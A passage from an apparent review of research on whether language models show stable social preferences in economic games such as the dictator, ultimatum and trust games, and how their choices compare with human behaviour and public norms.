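The researchers then used the weights and habits estimated in one game, unchanged, to predict choices in another. In most cases the predictions were at least as accurate as those of a perfect planner with the instructed weights. Estimates from the collective-risk game worked best, perhaps because that game resembles both of the others. The comparison with the perfect planner somewhat favors the estimates, because the planner makes no allowance for noise. But the estimates also did better on the simplest measure, how often the choice predicted as most likely was the one made, with exceptions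 for Qwen and Muse.

This is good evidence that a model follows an instruction similarly across games. It is much weaker evidence that models have stable preferences of their own, because the transfer test used personas and kept the same one in both games. Without a persona, the study has only three models to compare, too few to tell whether a model that is more altruistic than others in one game is also more altruistic in the next. All three showed almost no altruism in any of the three games. The games also had much in common, including scripted partners and a similar story about a community, and each had only one wording.

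*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, found the same contrast between measured and instructed preferences. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B, played the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing either to take 75 percent of a pot, which ends the game and leaves the other player 25 percent, or to pass, which lets the pot grow. A player who takes on the first turn gets 30 points. If the first player passes and the second then takes, the first gets only 20, although both could earn far more by passing several times.

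Most models' choices in this game changed little with the wording. Their social value orientation, measured with the standard slider task, was less stable, shifting with the type of prompt and the order of the options, so it is a poor predictor of how a model will play. But when the researchers told the models to adopt orientations taken from real participants' profiles, more prosocial profiles generally made them less likely to take the pot. This reduced the average error between the models' play and people's by 25 percent in one version of the game and 36 percent in the other, though the match was still not very close. In the first version, a program that flipped a coin at every turn matched people better than six of the eight models did.

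### Even splits without a dislike of inequality

The near-zero weight on the payoff gap seems to contradict the dictator-game estimates, in which most of the models Cook and colleagues tested appeared strongly averse to inequality. Part of the explanation is that equal weight on both payoffs can make an even split attractive to a model.

In Fehr-Schmidt terms, β here equals a + q/m, so a model with a = 0.5 and no dislike of gaps (q = 0) is at the dictator's threshold of 1/2. Every split of 10 dollars is then equally good to it, and any dislike of gaps makes the even split the best choice. For example, with q/m = 0.02, keeping everything has a utility of 5 − 0.2 = 4.8 dollars, while an even split has a utility of 5 dollars.

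However, equal weights alone cannot explain why GPT-4o always divided the money evenly. An advantage of 0.2 is small, so it would produce even splits nearly every time only if the model's choices contained very little noise, or if the model also tended to pick equal numbers.

Budget lines, which vary the price of giving, can distinguish the two motives. The battery included 58 budget-line menus that trade one person's payoff against the other's, so its low estimate of q is more trustworthy than an estimate from ordinary dictator games. The low estimate is also evidence against maximin. With a = 0.5 and q/m = 0.5, the formula equals half the total minus half the gap, which is the lower of the two payoffs. A model that favoured the worse-off person would therefore have had a sizeable q. The three models' choices in the menus looked more like those of a planner trying to raise the total.

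Because of this, the even splits made by Cook and colleagues' models are no reason to expect a strong dislike of inequality in other tasks. Those models were different and mostly older, so they may not have had the same preferences.

### Stated principles and actual decisions

Researchers can also ask a model which principle it supports and then see whether its decisions follow it. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash this way. Five of its items concerned equality and fairness. For each one, the models answered a general question in 11 wordings, then several questions about specific situations. The deviation is the difference between the share of general answers that support a principle and the share of situational answers that follow it. For example, if a model supports a principle in 9 of 11 general answers but follows it in only 5 of 10 situations,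 the deviation is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32.

On the fairness items, the average deviation was 0.20 for GPT-4.1 and 0.25 for Gemini, compared with 0.37 and 0.36 across all topics. These deviations are uncertain. The five items had only 23 specific questions between them, so a single answer typically moved an item's result by about 0.2.

One fairness example also shows how hard it is to match a decision to a principle. GPT-4.1 agreed in 10 of 11 wordings that pay should depend on contribution. It was then asked why a colleague who had contributed 5 percent less than others insisted on equal bonuses, and it answered that the colleague wanted more money. When the prompt said "you" instead of "your colleague", it answered that performance is hard to measure. Gu and colleagues count the second answer as a departure from the principle, but the question was about someone's motive, not how to divide the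 bonuses. The answers show a self-serving double standard, but GPT-4.1 could give both and still pay everyone by contribution.

The results also depend on whether a model may decline to choose. Gu and colleagues had to leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84 percent of the general questions. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and justice. It compared how each model ranked the values in answers to general questions with the ranking implied by its choices in moral dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the general questions, presumably because only its firmer views remained. When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the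 correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them because few clear choices were left. A low correlation may therefore mean that a model had no view on most of the comparisons, rather than that it acted against its views.

A preference that accurately predicts a model's choices may have no influence on its behaviour in other tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), seven models chose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. A ranking fitted to those choices predicted new choices of the same kind with 94 percent accuracy. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges preferred the texts written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from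 chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the preferred text in 77 percent of comparisons, so they could have written better texts. The models may not have taken the sponsor seriously, but they did not ignore the promise completely, since they wrote worse texts when the promised outcome was harmful.

### The same game in other words

If a model's preference changes when only the wording of a task changes, testing it in a different game may be too demanding. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote 40 versions of each of seven tasks, keeping the payoffs the same across versions of a task. They fitted a regression to a model's choices in some versions and used it to predict the choices in another. They compared this regression with one fitted directly to that other version, scoring the difference from 0 (interchangeable) to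 1 (completely different).

| Task | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Choosing between lotteries | 0.05 |
| Public goods game | 0.46 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.48 |
| Dictator game | 0.53 |
| Trust game | 0.53 |

The social games scored far worse than the lotteries, which suggests that measurements of risk attitudes carry over between wordings better than measurements of generosity. But the scale exaggerates the problem because it measures the worst case and can treat two slightly different predictions as completely different. On a more ordinary measure, adding the wording to a regression explained only about 8 percentage points more of the variation in choices, averaged over the tasks, or 3 points when the models reasoned in writing first. Written reasoning made choices more predictable across wordings on average, but less predictable in the ultimatum game.

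The four models tested on all seven tasks were fairly old or small, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 3.1 8B. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did well, but Dong and colleagues tested it only on lotteries and two strategic tasks, none of which involves sharing.

Earlier models were also inconsistent across versions of the trust game. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard through their websites between November 2023 and January 2024. As a selfish sender with 12 points, Claude gave 20 percent in a single round, 66 percent at the start of a six-round game, and 18 percent at the start of a six-round game that might end early. The two six-round games are nearly the same, so no stable preference explains such a large difference between them.

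The models also responded to their partners differently from people. When a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, human senders gave about 14 points more in the next round, while ChatGPT-4 hardly changed the amount it gave and Claude gave about 2 points less. However, the models wrote both sides of several games in a single request instead of reacting to another player, so these results are weak evidence about how they treat a partner.

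### The same gap in people

People's preferences carry over between tasks more reliably than models' do, though far from perfectly. Saponara and colleagues note that in an experiment with 326 participants, people's social value orientation correlated with how cooperatively they played the centipede game. Researchers do not yet have as much reason to trust such measures for models as for people. Abels and colleagues point out that researchers trust them for people because the scores are reliable and predict choices with real money at stake.

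In the human data that Ou and colleagues used for comparison, how well one choice predicted another depended on the second task. The 82 participants, all women, also played a dictator game with 50 units. Those who gave away less than 5 units later sent about half of their points as senders in a single-round trust game, while those who gave at least 15 sent about two thirds. As receivers, however, the two groups returned almost the same share of their points, 18 and 20 percent. The difference was larger in the first round of the repeated game, at 28 and 37 percent. Each group had only about 25 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but giving in the dictator game was clearly a poor predictor of how much people returned in the single-round trust game.

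The strength of a preference can also change with the task. People's envy coefficients differ between individual choices and strategic games, so it is not unusual for a model's coefficients to differ between menus and games. The shift in Abels and colleagues' models is more serious because retaliation cannot explain it. The models stopped giving weight to the partner's payoff even when the partner followed a fixed rule and had done nothing to provoke retaliation.

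## Do results from human experiments carry over to language models?

People's preferences also shift from task to task, so a model can be inconsistent across games and still resemble people. Researchers often have the more practical question of how well a result found in people predicts what a model will do.

A model can match people on one measure but not on another. Suppose half of a group gives 5 dollars out of 10 and the other half gives nothing. A model that gives 2.50 dollars every time matches the group's average but behaves like none of its members. A model that gives 5 dollars in half of its conversations and nothing in the others matches both the average and the spread. But people give more when the recipient is a friend, and the model may not. Even if it does give more, it may be repeating a famous result instead of weighing anyone's payoff. A full comparison therefore covers the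 average, the spread, the response to treatments (deliberate changes to the experiment) and whether the game measures the same thing in a model as in a person.

### Why human results might carry over

Horton and colleagues argue that a language model is an implicit model of people, which they call *Homo silicus*. Its training text includes research papers with theories and experimental results about social behaviour, as well as ordinary writing in which people haggle, complain about prices and explain their decisions. One of their examples comes from the Book of Proverbs, where a buyer criticises the goods and then boasts about the purchase. Further training makes the model follow instructions, so a researcher can give it money, a goal and a situation and observe what it does.

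One objection is that language models learn from people's words, which differ from their actions. Horton and colleagues reply that the training text also includes records of purchases and passages where people reveal their true intentions. This reply is more convincing for prices than for gifts, because people give about half as much in the dictator game when even the experimenter can't see their choice, and such private choices rarely leave a written record.

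The argument also mainly concerns using models to learn about people. It gives less reason to expect an assistant to share people's preferences when it acts as itself, because its developers trained it to be helpful rather than to behave like a typical person.

### Do the averages match?

Horton and colleagues tested their idea on six of Charness and Rabin's games, in which one person chooses between two fixed allocations. For example, the chooser might get 600 and the other person 400 under one allocation, and 300 and 700 under the other. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model played each game 100 times at a temperature of 1.

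Without a persona, the models chose quite differently from the original participants. GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek tended to choose the option with the highest total payoff, while Llama chose more selfishly. The original paper was almost certainly in their training data, so Horton and colleagues take the mismatch as evidence that the models were not reciting it. That seems right, but the paper could still have influenced their choices. A model may have learned the paper's general argument about efficiency without memorising that 52 percent of people chose the left-hand option in a particular game.

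When told to adopt a persona that cared only about fairness, the total payoff or its own payoff, the models nearly always chose accordingly. The researchers looked for the mixture of these three personas that best reproduced the human choices. For Claude, Llama and DeepSeek, the best mixture contained no fairness personas, and for GPT-4o it contained 10 percent. Across the four models, 37 to 49 percent of the personas in the best mixture cared about the total payoff and 51 to 56 percent about their own.

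These mixtures also predicted human choices in Charness and Rabin's two-stage games, where one player can either settle for a fixed allocation or let the other player choose. The mean squared error fell from 0.182 without personas to 0.094 with the mixtures, so the typical miss fell from about 43 percentage points to 31. This is a clear improvement, but the error is still large. In the six original games, guessing that half of people choose each option would miss by about 27 points. Calculating the same baseline for the two-stage games would show whether the mixtures predict choices there better than that guess.

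A larger comparison from August 2026, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, also found few matches between models and humans. It set a margin around each human average in advance and counted a model as matching only if the model's 90 percent confidence interval fell within that margin. Its public-goods game lasted ten rounds.

| Behaviour | Human average | Margin | Models that matched |
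|---|---|---|---|
| First contribution to the pot | 50% | ±10 points | 8 of 11 |
| Last contribution to the pot | 15% | ±10 points | 0 of 11 |
| Ultimatum offer | 40% | ±5 points | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator gift | 28% | ±5 points | 0 of 12 |

The good result for first contributions may be a coincidence. Seven of the twelve models offered between 47 and 51 percent in the ultimatum game, so many of them seem to answer "half" in any game. That answer is right for first contributions but wrong for the other three. All twelve were open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card, and several were old, so stronger models may do better.

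Newer and larger models do not converge on a human-like average either. Polachek and colleagues repeated an experiment on ten models that had first been run with Indian villagers. Four models were consistently more generous than the villagers, two were consistently less generous, and the other four were more or less generous depending on the amount at stake. Models also differ from people in how they divide goods and judge shares.

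### Does the spread match?

Horton and colleagues compare a language model to a random number generator. A model trained on numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1 would produce numbers across that range, rather than 0.5 every time. By the same logic, a hundred answers from one model could reproduce the variety in a hundred people's answers.

In practice, models' answers usually vary too little. In Horton and colleagues' snow-shovel experiment, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 100 times in about half of the combinations of price and political identity. Araujo and Uhlig planned to repeat each ultimatum prompt 100 times but ran only 50 repetitions because the answers varied so little. Of the four models that Wang and colleagues compared with people, only Llama 3.1 8B gave answers that varied nearly as much as people's. The random-number comparison applies to a model trained only to predict text,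 and later training as an assistant may narrow the model's answers.

Giving each run a different persona does not reliably make a model's choices as varied as people's. Ma tested this in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* with ten models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model played 10,000 dictator games, with a new age, gender, occupation, income and personality type drawn at random for each game. Most models still gave either nothing or half. These amounts were also common among people in Engel's meta-study, where about 36 percent gave nothing and 17 percent gave half, but 5 percent gave everything and around 42 percent chose some other amount.

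Personas can also make a model's answers more varied without bringing them closer to those of the real groups. Wang and colleagues note that a model told to play a member of a group tends to answer like an outsider describing that group. In their games, personas significantly changed 36 percent of the average answers, and occupation mattered more than gender, age, education or ethnicity.

### Do treatments have the same effect?

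A model that gives too much on average could still be useful for studying people if it responded to changes as they do. Ma's study also tested this by varying the personas, whether the recipient was a friend, a stranger or a stranger whom the dictator would meet afterwards, whether the dictator could also take money, and how much money was at stake. Ma checked each effect against the direction expected from human studies.

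| Change | Models that moved in the human direction |
|---|---|
| The dictator will meet the stranger afterwards | 8 of 10 |
| The dictator can also take money | 7 of 10 |
| The recipient is a friend | 6 of 10 |
| The stake is larger | 5 of 10 |

Across all the changes, including those to the persona, Llama 3.1 405B shifted in the same direction as people on 10 of 14 factors, and GPT-4o on only 2. The scores should be out of 12, because two of the factors, household income and the model's temperature setting, have no agreed human direction.

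Some of the failures are probably weak evidence about the models' preferences. Ma discarded answers with faulty arithmetic, which left only 535 usable games for Qwen2.5 7B, so effects in that model were hard to detect. The regressions also controlled for the words each model used to explain its decision. If having a friend as the recipient makes a model write more warmly and give more, controlling for the warm words hides part of the effect. GPT-4o had about 9,600 usable games, so its weak response to personas is better established.

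Results from 2026 are mixed too. Five of the 10 models that Polachek and colleagues tested offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, as people do. In human public-goods games, contributions usually fall over time, as people who are willing to contribute notice that others are not. Only one model in the August 2026 benchmark showed this decline. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, but a simple program that matched other players' contributions followed the human pattern well.

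Models matched human results most closely when prompted to imitate particular people, such as Moon and colleagues' simulated Democrats and Republicans, but successful imitation is weak evidence about what an assistant chooses when it isn't asked to imitate anyone.

### Predicting what people give

A model can predict how people behave without behaving that way itself. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) tested prediction separately in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, using the instructions from 108 dictator-game experiments in 12 countries. They gave each set of instructions to GPT-4, then a new model, and asked how 1,000 people in the country where the experiment was run would choose. They also tried Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which often misinterpreted the question.

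In the 94 standard games, GPT-4 predicted an average gift of 42.4 percent, while people gave an average of 30.6 percent. The full distribution was available for 41 of the games.

| Gift | People | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 therefore predicted the right three groups but far too many complete altruists. The figure for even splits may be too low. In the paper's worked example, GPT-4 assigned 350 of the 1,000 people to an even split, but the printed coding gives that option 0.05 instead of 0.35. This may be only a misprint, but the conclusion that GPT-4 underestimated people's preference for equality depends on the coding being right.

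GPT-4 was better at predicting the direction of some treatment effects. It correctly predicted that fewer people would give when they could also take. In another set of games, people could keep everything or give everything, and only the verb describing the choice changed. The share who gave ranged from 5 percent when the generous option was to "boost" the other person to 29 percent when the selfish option was to "steal". GPT-4 predicted 37 and 55 percent. It correctly predicted that "steal" would increase giving but greatly overestimated the level, and it failed to predict that "boost" would produce less giving than most of the other verbs.

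Capraro and colleagues suggest that training with human feedback may have made GPT-4 too optimistic about people. They did not test this explanation, and their result describes an older model. Horton and colleagues cite several later studies in which models predicted the results of unseen surveys and experiments. Rerunning the 108 games on current models would show whether they are still too optimistic.

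### The same outcome by a different route

Even when people and models reach similar outcomes, they may do so for different reasons. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* studied this in decisions made by pairs. Each player chose one of nine locations to look for food in. Locations further out offered larger rewards but a higher risk of capture by a predator, and a captured player lost a fixed amount. After 120 rounds alone, players spent 60 rounds in pairs. Each player predicted their partner's choice and then made their own, and the pair went to the midpoint between the two choices. Rewards and losses were doubled and split equally.

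The researchers compared 764 people with 800 agents running on Llama 3.3 70B. Without personas, the agents' risk preferences varied only about half as much as people's, so the researchers gave the agents cautious, neutral or risk-taking personas.

Among both people and agents, partners moved towards each other. The agents gave the partner's outcome less weight on average than people did (0.21 against 0.34), and for 42 percent of the agents the weight was zero or negative. People tended to move closer when their partner had just done so, but the agents showed no detectable response of this kind. The cautious partner conceded more among the agents, whereas the bolder partner conceded more among people.

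The researchers conclude that agents value their partners less. But both partners always earned the same amount, so nobody could give up money for the other's benefit. The weight probably reflects how far a player accommodates the partner's taste for risk, which is different from generosity in a dictator game. The personas also specified the agents' attitudes to risk, so an agent that kept to its preferred location was partly following its instructions. The study tested only one model, and the weight varied widely between persona pairings, so the difference between 0.21 and 0.34 is weak evidence about language models in general. The missing back-and-forth is more informative, because the final compromise alone would not have revealed it.

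### Do models recognise the experiment?

Few human participants have read the literature on the game they are playing, but a language model has almost certainly been trained on it. The model's answers sometimes reflect this. GPT-4 appealed to findings from behavioral economics and game theory when it predicted gifts in the dictator game for Capraro and colleagues, and Phi 4 referred to commonly accepted offers in Cook and colleagues' dictator game.

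Araujo and Uhlig found little sign of copying in their models' written reasons. In a later version of their paper, they attribute the very generous offers to the risk of rejection. But people's rejection of low offers is a famous result of these experiments, and a model could have learned about it from the literature even if it copied no numbers. Some copying of numbers could also be missing from the written reasons.

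Researchers have several stronger tests, and each answers a different question.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model, in a separate conversation, to name the experiment | Whether the model can recognise it | Whether recognition affected the choice |
| Name the experiment in the prompt | Whether drawing attention to it changes the choice | Whether the model had already recognised it |
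| Change the story and keep the payoffs | Whether the choice depends on the familiar wording | Whether the new story calls for different behaviour |
| Change the payoffs so that the famous answer no longer pays | Whether the choice follows the new payoffs | Why the model departs from them |
| Invent a new game | Whether the model can manage without a known result | How people would play, until someone tests them |

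Lightly disguising a game may not stop a model from recognising it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) rewrote the rules of simple board games such as tic-tac-toe. Models often identified the original game under mild disguises, but much less often under heavier ones. They mostly played about as well under the disguises, so their play did not seem to depend on recognising the game. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes that paraphrasing exam questions deals with word-for-word memory, but that dealing with knowledge absorbed from many sources requires genuinely new questions. Charness and Rabin's two-stage games do not meet that standard, because they come from the same paper as the games that Horton and colleagues used to choose their mixtures.

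Changing the payoffs is more revealing. The August 2026 benchmark included an ultimatum game in which a responder who rejects gets 40 points, so anyone who cares only about money should reject every offer below 40. Most models never proposed an amount at which this rule differs from ordinary human behaviour, so the researchers presented responders with a fixed list of offers from 10 to 50. Only one of the twelve models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, had the correct threshold. It was also the only one trained to reason. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when rejecting would have given it 40, so it seems not to have responded to the payoffs at all.

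Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, even though rejecting would have paid it 40 points. The paper calls this the clearest case of a memorised boundary, since people tend to reject offers below about a third. But a responder with no envy and a mild dislike of being ahead would make the same choices. If the proposer gets nothing after a rejection, a responder who rejects is ahead by 40 points, and the Fehr-Schmidt formula gives a utility of 40 − 40β, where β is the guilt coefficient. With a β of 0.2, that utility is 32, so the responder rejects 30 and accepts 33. This β is below the human average, and the absence of envy would also explain why the model had no threshold in the ordinary game.

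Varying the payment for rejecting would distinguish between the two explanations. A memorised threshold should stay near 33 whatever the payment. If the model instead has a β of 0.2 and no envy, its threshold should fall to 16 when rejecting pays 20 and rise to 48 when it pays 60.

### Should a model match people?

Whether a mismatch with human behaviour is a fault depends on what the model is for. A researcher simulating a survey needs the model to reproduce people's selfishness and favouritism, but someone who asks a model to divide money for them may want neither. Ma points out, for example, that deliberate efforts to remove stereotypes could explain why GPT-4o doesn't vary its gifts with gender.

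*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* asked the public what a model should do when it acts for someone. In September 2025, 1,153 people in a representative British sample rated how appropriate each of the 11 whole-pound splits of £10 would be in the dictator game. Half rated the splits as choices made by a human dictator, and half as choices made by a model to which a person had delegated the decision. The four-point scale ran from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer in their group, so the ratings measure what people think the shared norm is, not just their own opinion.

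An even split received the highest rating in both groups, but people rated a model's decision lower than the same decision by a person for every gift from 0 to 7 pounds. The difference was largest at 4 pounds, where it was 0.21, about a third of a step on the scale. The difference was not significant for gifts of 8 pounds or more.

A second experiment, with 1,505 Americans in October 2025, asked how appropriate it is to reject each possible offer in the ultimatum game.

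| Who makes the offer and who responds | Compared with two people |
|---|---|
| A model offers, a person responds | Rejecting less than half: no significant difference. Rejecting more than half: more appropriate, by 0.12 to 0.17 |
| A person offers, a model responds | No significant difference for any offer |

The researchers conclude that a model should be neither stingy nor too generous, and that people accept it as an enforcer of fairness. The evidence against stinginess is fairly good, although people also rated the model lower for an even split, so some of them may dislike delegating the decision. The evidence against excessive generosity is more indirect because it comes from ratings of the person who rejects the offer, not of the model that makes it. Raters may have thought an offer of 8 out of 10 from a model was a mistake worth undoing. In the dictator game, raters did not object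 more to very large gifts from a model than from a person.

The finding about enforcement shows that people don't strongly object to enforcement by models, but it doesn't establish that they treat models and people exactly alike. When the offer was nothing, people rated a model's rejection 0.11 lower than a person's. This difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests, but the interval around it extends to 0.20.

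By these standards, a model that always gives half behaves better than one that copies people, who give about 28 percent on average. But the raters had no money at stake, and a person who delegates the decision to a model might prefer one that keeps more.
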